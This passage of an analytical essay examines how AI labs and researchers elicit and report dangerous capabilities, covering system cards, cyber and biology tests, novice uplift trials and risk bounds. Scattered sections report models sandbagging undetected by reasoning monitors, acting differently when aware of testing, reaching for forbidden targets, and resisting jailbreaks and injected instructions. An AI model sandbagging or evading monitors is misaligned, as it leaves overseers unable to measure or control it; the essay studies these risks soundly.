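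Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments, so a company with good tests but a vague framework would score badly. They acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so its 34% score applies to an older version.

These frameworks now have legal consequences. As Stelling and colleagues explain, companies can demonstrate compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a framework doesn't specify how evaluators must elicit a model's abilities, a regulator would struggle to prove that a weak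 test broke the company's commitment.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical based on both narrower and fuller tests. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws to exploit, so it doesn't test whether the model can find them. Astra scored 100%. In separate assessments led by security experts, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

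Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have come partly from memory, because Astra could have seen material about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Speech researchers take a similar precaution when they test a recogniser on recordings not used to train or tune it.

The table shows what the text of *Path to Astra* discloses about the setup of the cybersecurity tests.

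| Setting | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Access | Daybreak Blue, a level of access for defensive security work, not the public default |
| Tools | Not stated |
| Number of attempts | Not stated |
| Token budget | Not stated, though Astra used "far fewer output tokens" than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test |
| Extra training for the tests | Not stated |
| Runs with a tool or other part removed | Not stated |

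An announcement is shorter than a system card, so a missing detail isn't evidence that OpenAI's staff tested badly. In their survey of brain decoding, Yang and colleagues treat a missing control as an unknown, which is sensible here too. The missing settings do little to weaken the Critical rating, because even a few real successes show that Astra can do the task in some setup. But without those settings, readers can't estimate how reliably or cheaply an attacker could repeat the successes. The same omissions would have been a much bigger problem if OpenAI had concluded that Astra was below the threshold.

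OpenAI's tests of its safeguards follow the habits of decoding research more closely. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to give help it should refuse. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. In another, the attackers could adapt over several turns, and OpenAI measured the results for different numbers of attempts. The model passed only if it resisted every attempt.

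A safeguard can look much better when tested with one attempt than with many. On a test of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average. If each attack independently had that chance of failing, Astra would resist 1,000 in a row only 12% of the time. Reporting how the success rate changes with the number of attempts would be just as useful in tests of dangerous capabilities.

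OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, 19 days after publishing the card, because it had configured the earlier evaluations wrongly. Results can also be hard to compare when the setup is unclear. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident. The launch announcement gave 48% for a test based on the same incident. These may be different versions of the test. Astra made no such attempt in either.

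Evaluators also need to know how much further training could raise a score. Two months after Astra's launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained for security work and described it as "more capable at finding and fixing vulnerabilities". An attacker who stole a general model's weights could try similar training, though probably with less skill and worse data than OpenAI. A test of the general model alone would not measure any gain from that training.

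The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is clearer about which tests matter for the decision, because it separates the evaluations that bear on particular thresholds from "additional informational assessments". Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes descriptions of several new biology tests. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model can't have memorised them from published papers.

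A second test, EUREKA-Bench, asks a model to develop new prediction methods in computational biology. It scores a method's accuracy on results withheld from the model and scores its novelty separately, because a combined score could give the same total to a standard method that works well and an original one that fails. In a third test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to complete as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms. This is closer to an end-to-end test than exam questions are, but it leaves out practical work with real materials.

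AISI also removed a form of help from its own cybersecurity test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) explains that the designers of Zero Energy, the harder network that both Astra models solved, planted no route for the attacker to find and reviewed the design's security. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If the runs are independent, a true success rate below about 78% is unlikely, since a model with that rate would succeed in all 12 only 5% of the time. That estimate applies only to this network, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

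### Anthropic's cards and their critics

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2's help with biology by having teams use it on demanding research tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2 (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other). However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

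This exercise tests experts and a model together, which is more realistic than testing the model on questions alone. But the estimates of time saved depend on judgements about how long the work would have taken without the model. Participants may misjudge what they could have done without it, and graders may misjudge how fast a skilled team works. A comparison group without the model would let researchers measure the difference, much as the prior-only control does in brain-to-text research.

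The scores might also be too low. The card reports that teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools, not necessarily because of the model's ability. If the tools were at fault, some failures were spurious in METR's sense, and a better interface could have raised the scores. The card also describes failures that look more like real limits, such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

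Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's second biology threshold. But he objects that readers can't tell what score would have crossed it, and he doubts that this method will give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic admits in its policy that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will be decisive, so outsiders can't check the decision against a rule fixed beforehand.

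A different criticism, made in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), is that Anthropic measures how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test of its behaviour but gives little or no estimate of how this changes what the model does. In 43% of the model's transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found signs that it internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a significant choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures don't show whether either model behaved better or worse as a result. To find out, evaluators would have to change a model's belief about whether it is being tested and keep everything else the same.

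Corrections to Anthropic's earlier cards show why details about effort and budgets matter. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally stated that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "max" effort, the highest setting. Two days later, the company corrected this to "high" effort. An evaluator who tested only at "max" would therefore have missed the model's best score. Decoding researchers have likewise found that wider beams can make a transcript worse.

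Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first reported a limit of one million tokens for one of its tests, but was corrected to say that the model had an unlimited budget. A reader of the first version could reasonably have expected a larger budget to raise the score. The correction rules out a token limit as the explanation for a failure, although the model might still do better with different tools or more attempts.

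The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares it with earlier models, and Anthropic reports that it substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cybersecurity evaluations. This comparison helps track progress, but it can't show how much either model depended on its tools, because only the model changes.

### Old models in academic papers

Company cards at least test the company's newest models, but academic papers often test models well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among 12,668 papers, the median gap between the tested model and the best one publicly available at the time of testing was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

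This estimate depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the full-text papers give a date. Gringras and Salahshoor had to infer one for most of the others. If the inferred dates are too late, the estimate of 10.45 is too high, because it compares the tested models with some that were released after the tests. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, though researchers who report dates may also be more likely to test recent models. The typical paper is behind the frontier in both samples, but the gap is about a third as large among the papers that gave a date.

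The gap has separate causes. A paper may test an old model, or it may test a company's cheaper model when a stronger one is already available. It may also leave out the settings for reasoning, tools or prompts. Gringras and Salahshoor use a simple calculation to show how small losses could add up. If nine settings each let a model show 95% of what it could do, and the losses are independent, the paper measures

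0.95⁹ = 0.63,

or 63% of the model's full performance. With 90% for each setting, the result is 39%. They warn that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so these figures are only illustrations.

Gringras and Salahshoor's more detailed example has the same problem as OpenAI's figure for browsing speed. They use published scores to estimate that a weaker scaffold leaves 53% of performance, but the comparison also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate therefore mixes the effect of the scaffold with that of an older model, as they point out.

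They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting such settings, and want journals and funders to enforce it. The checklist would help readers see what a paper tested, but it couldn't show how the model would have done in another setup. The audit covers academic papers, so its figures don't measure the quality of tests by companies or government institutes.

### Where the comparison with decoding breaks down

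With language models, an evaluator can report component and end-to-end scores, tune on separate tasks and increase the search effort, much as with speech decoders. Isolating the prior is much harder, because a language model that attacks a simulated computer network has no weight *λ* that an evaluator could set to zero. The model is both component and prior, since it uses the same parameters to judge which plan is plausible and to carry that plan out.

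Evaluators can remove tools, hints and extra attempts, because these are outside the model. They can't cleanly remove the model's knowledge of computers while leaving its reasoning intact. They could train it to forget a subject, but this might damage other abilities, and they couldn't tell from the lower score which loss caused it.

Some tasks allow a prior-only control. In Bio-Probe, an evaluator could leave out the description of the experiment and give the model only the hypothesis. If the model did equally well, its score would reflect a general sense of which hypotheses tend to be right rather than an understanding of the experiment. But 21 results are too few to detect a small difference between the two scores. If each result supplied one yes-or-no question, somebody flipping a coin would get at least 15 right about 4% of the time. The control makes little sense for a test that asks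 a model to exploit a flaw in a program, because without the program there is nothing to exploit.

Decoding researchers can also compare each output with a correct text, so the word error rate leaves little room for opinion once they agree on the transcript. The graders in Anthropic's biology exercise had to judge whether a research plan was feasible, and experts can disagree about that. A second group of graders would show how much the scores depend on who gives them, but agreement between graders wouldn't prove that a plan would work.

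Tuning is also a much smaller problem in decoding than in elicitation. Baevski and colleagues had only two weights to adjust. An evaluator of a language model can change the wording of every prompt, the choice of tools and the structure of the scaffold, with no complete list of possibilities to work through.

A language model might perform worse because it detects that it is being tested, which isn't a concern with a speech recogniser. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without monitors of its reasoning catching it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade those monitors, so the result doesn't show that Astra hid its abilities in ordinary evaluations, but it does mean that evaluators can't rule that out from the model's written reasoning alone.

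Evaluators can test their own methods on a model with a known hidden ability. METR's guidelines suggest using a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A second team that doesn't know the password then tries to elicit the ability. The developers know how well the model performs with the password, so they can measure directly how much of the ability the team failed to elicit. If the team can't unlock the model, its low scores for other models deserve less trust. Success would be only limited reassurance, because a model that hides its abilities without its developers intending it might be harder to unlock.

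## What an elicited score can and cannot say about risk

Passing a test proves that a model can do the task in at least one setup. To call a model safe, a company has to show that nobody will get it to do something dangerous in any setup they can build.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Let *q* be the best success rate that evaluators achieved. If users could build the same setup, *q* is a lower bound on what they could achieve. A safety claim requires an upper bound on users' success rates that is below *T*, the level at which the model becomes dangerous.

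*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can't set upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out its best performance. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a published test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several.

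This argument rules out a bound that covers every conceivable setup. For misuse by people, a company needs less than that, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators then have to consider only what humans can elicit. A low score can bound the risk of misuse if three premises hold:

- Effort: the evaluators try at least as hard, and as skilfully, as the people who might misuse the model.
- Access: the evaluators have equal or better access to the model and to useful tools.
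- Margin: the score is far enough below *T* to allow for tools that people will invent later.

If the premises about effort and access hold, no user can beat *q* today. If later tools add at most *m*, no user will beat *q* + *m*, and the model stays below the threshold as long as *q* + *m* < *T*. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the evaluators reached 20%. The argument then works only if later tools add less than 30 percentage points. (These figures, and those in the examples below, are invented.)

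The test tasks also have to be no harder than the real ones. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task will probably fail the full task, but failing an unusually hard version is only weak evidence that it would fail the real one.

### Do evaluators try as hard as attackers?

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting it, training it or building a scaffold around it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates what the model might do when new inputs unlock behaviour it never showed in tests.

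To set an upper limit on what people can do with the model, Redwood compares the labour and skill of the evaluators with those of the likely attackers. A test team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model. The effort premise is therefore plausible for lone terrorists, but much less so for a hostile state, whose abilities are secret and may exceed the evaluators'. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that such a state might find it easier to pursue its goals without the model, unless the model exceeds human ability or makes attacks much cheaper.

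Harmless users complicate the comparison because there are so many of them. Suppose each of the 100 contractors has a 1 in 500 chance of discovering a much better way to use the model. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 18%. If a million ordinary users each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, about 100 of them will discover it, and an attacker only has to read what one of them publishes. Redwood accepts that no test team can match the whole research community, but argues that the team can keep up by reading the same publications as the attackers and testing again.

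Evaluators can make up for some missing effort with better access. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes experts testing a "railfree" variant of the model on sensitive biology questions before its release. An evaluator who doesn't have to get past refusals can spend the time on the task itself. But a model without safeguards is dangerous to keep, so the developer has to secure it more tightly. Evaluators also lose their advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because attackers can then remove the safeguards too. And extra access can't make up for things only attackers have, such as years of time or specialised equipment.

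### What new inputs might unlock

A comparison with human attackers doesn't help if the danger comes from the model itself. Redwood's example is a model that writes a company's software and might insert backdoors. In such a case, evaluators need to know whether the model held back during the test, or whether an unfamiliar situation would bring out an ability they never saw.

Evaluators can start with a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow all instructions. This training should remove a general reluctance to help with harmful tasks, because the reluctance appears often enough for training to correct it. It may not remove sandbagging that occurs only on a few important tasks. Redwood thought models at the time probably couldn't sandbag so selectively, but that assumption is weaker now that OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on purpose without its monitors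 detecting it.

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model on dangerous tasks. Suppose they train it on five tasks and test it on five others. If the model was holding back on all ten, the training may stop it from doing so on any of them. But if it was holding back on only one of the test tasks, the training never addresses that behavior.

More training tasks would help, but people have to write the demonstrations, which is expensive, and these may teach a worse method than the model's own. On a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did, so a model that imitated the humans might do worse. People also can't demonstrate abilities that no human has. Fine-tuning can also lead testers to overestimate the original model's ability, by teaching it a skill it lacked.

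Elicitation is therefore better at bounding what people can do with a model than what the model might do by itself. Barnett and Thiergart consider bounding the latter an unsolved problem, even in theory. Redwood is less pessimistic and treats whether elicitation succeeds as an empirical question.

### Margins, forecasts and repeated tests

Even a sound bound can fail when somebody invents a better tool. Developers can allow for this by leaving a safety margin, but they will then sometimes restrict a model that would have been harmless. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for more precise risk measurement partly to reduce the need for large margins.

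It's also hard to know how large the margin should be. In the scaffold experiments described earlier, changing the scaffold altered some scores by less than two percentage points and one by 44. The effect of an improvement also depends on the starting score. If a new tool multiplies the odds of success by four, a score of 2% rises to 7.5%, but a score of 20% rises to 50%. A margin based on past improvements will be too small if a future improvement is larger.

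Some company policies have relied on the hope that easier warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the time between tests. The two could also appear together if the same advance in training causes both.

Forecasts can make the choice of margin less arbitrary. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with a budget of ten million tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds six percentage points. An attacker with 160 million tokens has four more doublings, so the forecast is 44%, still below a threshold of 50%. But evaluators need enough long runs to estimate how much each doubling adds, and a better scaffold that added ten points at every budget would bring the result to 54%, over the threshold.

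Redwood also recommends retesting. It divides a changing deployment into periods in which the model and its tools stay roughly the same, with a new evaluation for each. Every evaluation takes staff and computing power, and attackers may find a new method between tests. Retesting helps only if the developer can still tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. If the weights stay private and secure, the margin only has to cover what people invent before the next test. A developer who publishes the weights can't recall them, so the margin has to cover everything people will invent while the model remains useful.

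### A trial with beginners in a real laboratory

A person who uses a model is part of the composed system. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that beats experts on written questions also makes beginners competent at practical work. The participants in this 153-person trial, mentioned earlier, had little laboratory experience. Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes it as the largest and longest of its kind.

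The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that modelled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

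The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It found no significant difference, but that isn't evidence that the models gave no help.

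Other measures suggested a modest benefit. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large average effect unlikely, but only for similar people using the AI models of that time.

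The main models were from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and are now far behind the best. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case or the effect of better tools built around the models. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial wasn't an end-to-end test.

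The result surprised many specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists overestimated success the most, at 30% and 40%. Experts may forget how hard their field's basic tasks are for beginners, but this explanation is speculative because the survey included only 17 virologists.

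### Why people can get less from a model than it has to offer

A language model and weak brain data did better together than either did alone, but a person and a model can do worse together than the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. However, the models alone often did better than the beginners using AI.

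The user decides what to ask and which answer to accept, so a beginner is a faulty checker in the sense used earlier. Someone who can't recognise a wrong answer may reject the model's good advice or follow its bad advice. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the task where the researchers checked, people who used the models more did no better.

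The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues' result and the laboratory trial suggest AI helps more with digital work than with physical work. But the two studies differ in other ways too. Most of Zhang and colleagues' written problems went to only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI.

Participants in the laboratory also faced obstacles other than practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyzed the trial's records. They looked at one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 members of the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 (21%) finished the task, which seemed to show that most of the 56 had failed at the practical work.

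Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%. The models in the trial had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit, but better advice is only a component result and doesn't show how many more beginners would finish the work.

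A later trial in cybersecurity also found little effect on complete tasks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI between September 2025 and January 2026. Nearly everyone failed the harder of the three multi-stage exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for beginners and by five points for people with technical experience, but the estimates for complete exercises were generally not statistically significant. Half of the AI users had requests refused, so the results may understate what the same people could do with a model that has no safeguards. The results also don't set an upper bound for today's models, which can complete long simulated attacks without a skilled user.

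### The gain over existing tools

The trials compared AI users with a control group because a model adds to risk only if it lets somebody do more than they could without it. This added danger is the model's *marginal risk*. If actors of type *a* make *N*ₐ attempts, and the model raises their success rate from *b*ₐ to *c*ₐ, the number of extra successes is

Σₐ *N*ₐ(*c*ₐ − *b*ₐ).

Suppose beginners make 1,000 attempts at something harmful, and a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. The rate quadruples, but this adds only three successes. If the model also raises the success rate of skilled teams from 40% to 60% over 20 attempts, it adds four successes, even though their rate grows by only half. A study that reports only the ratio for beginners could miss most of the added danger. This is one reason CSIS wants evaluators to compare what beginners, experts, organisations and states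 can each do with and without a model.

AI can also change the number of attempts. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped beginners most at the start of an exercise, and they suggest that it gave people basic skills and the motivation to continue. A model that leads more people to try could increase the risk even if it hardly changed each attempt's chance of success.

The measured effect of a model depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Hong and colleagues blocked all AI models for their control group, so they measured the effect of having AI at all. A company deciding whether to release a new model might compare it with models that anyone can already download. That comparison is fair for a single decision, and it is why the dispute over small models and software flaws mattered. But it can hide a large change over time. If each of five releases raises a beginner's success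 rate by four percentage points over the previous one, every release looks minor, although together they add 20 points.

Other obstacles also stand between a measured gain and actual harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimated risk only roughly doubled, even though the AI group's success rate was five times as high, presumably because the forecasters thought that much of the risk came from other people or depended on other steps. These estimates are opinions about a rare event, so they are more useful for illustrating the reasoning than for measuring the danger.

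Trials like these are too slow to run before every release. One of the laboratory trial's organisers reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out (METR, 2026). He proposes running about two such trials a year to check whether the faster tests used in between can be trusted. This would leave months in which nobody knows how much a new model helps people, which he considers tolerable only if the developer can tighten its safeguards later and misuse in the meantime is unlikely.

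### Publishing elicitation methods

Outsiders can judge the premise about effort only if they know what the evaluators did. But if the evaluators publish a prompt or scaffold that worked, attackers can use it too. Barnett and Thiergart note that a bound on misuse may depend on attackers lacking some of the evaluators' tools. Publishing the test causes a different problem, because developers could train their models on the questions.

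CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough for auditors to check their methods and limitations, without giving instructions that would enable misuse. Evaluators could, for instance, publish the team's size and experience, the hours it worked, the kinds of tools it used and the score at each token budget. These details help readers much more than attackers. Auditors could examine the exact prompts, scaffolds and training data in a secure facility, which fits the *Singapore Consensus*'s call for secure infrastructure for outside audits.

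Under this arrangement, most readers have to trust a few auditors. Other evaluators can't learn from methods they never see, so they may keep underestimating their own models. Secrecy also protects a method only until somebody else discovers it. A general technique, such as a better way to summarise a long run, may be rediscovered quickly because ordinary programmers want it too.

Before publishing their trial, Hong and colleagues had a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of publication. The board wasn't fully independent, because two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it. Rodriguez and colleagues later examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and reclassified 23 people who had originally counted as choosing the right materials, an error that readers could not have found from the published success rates alone.
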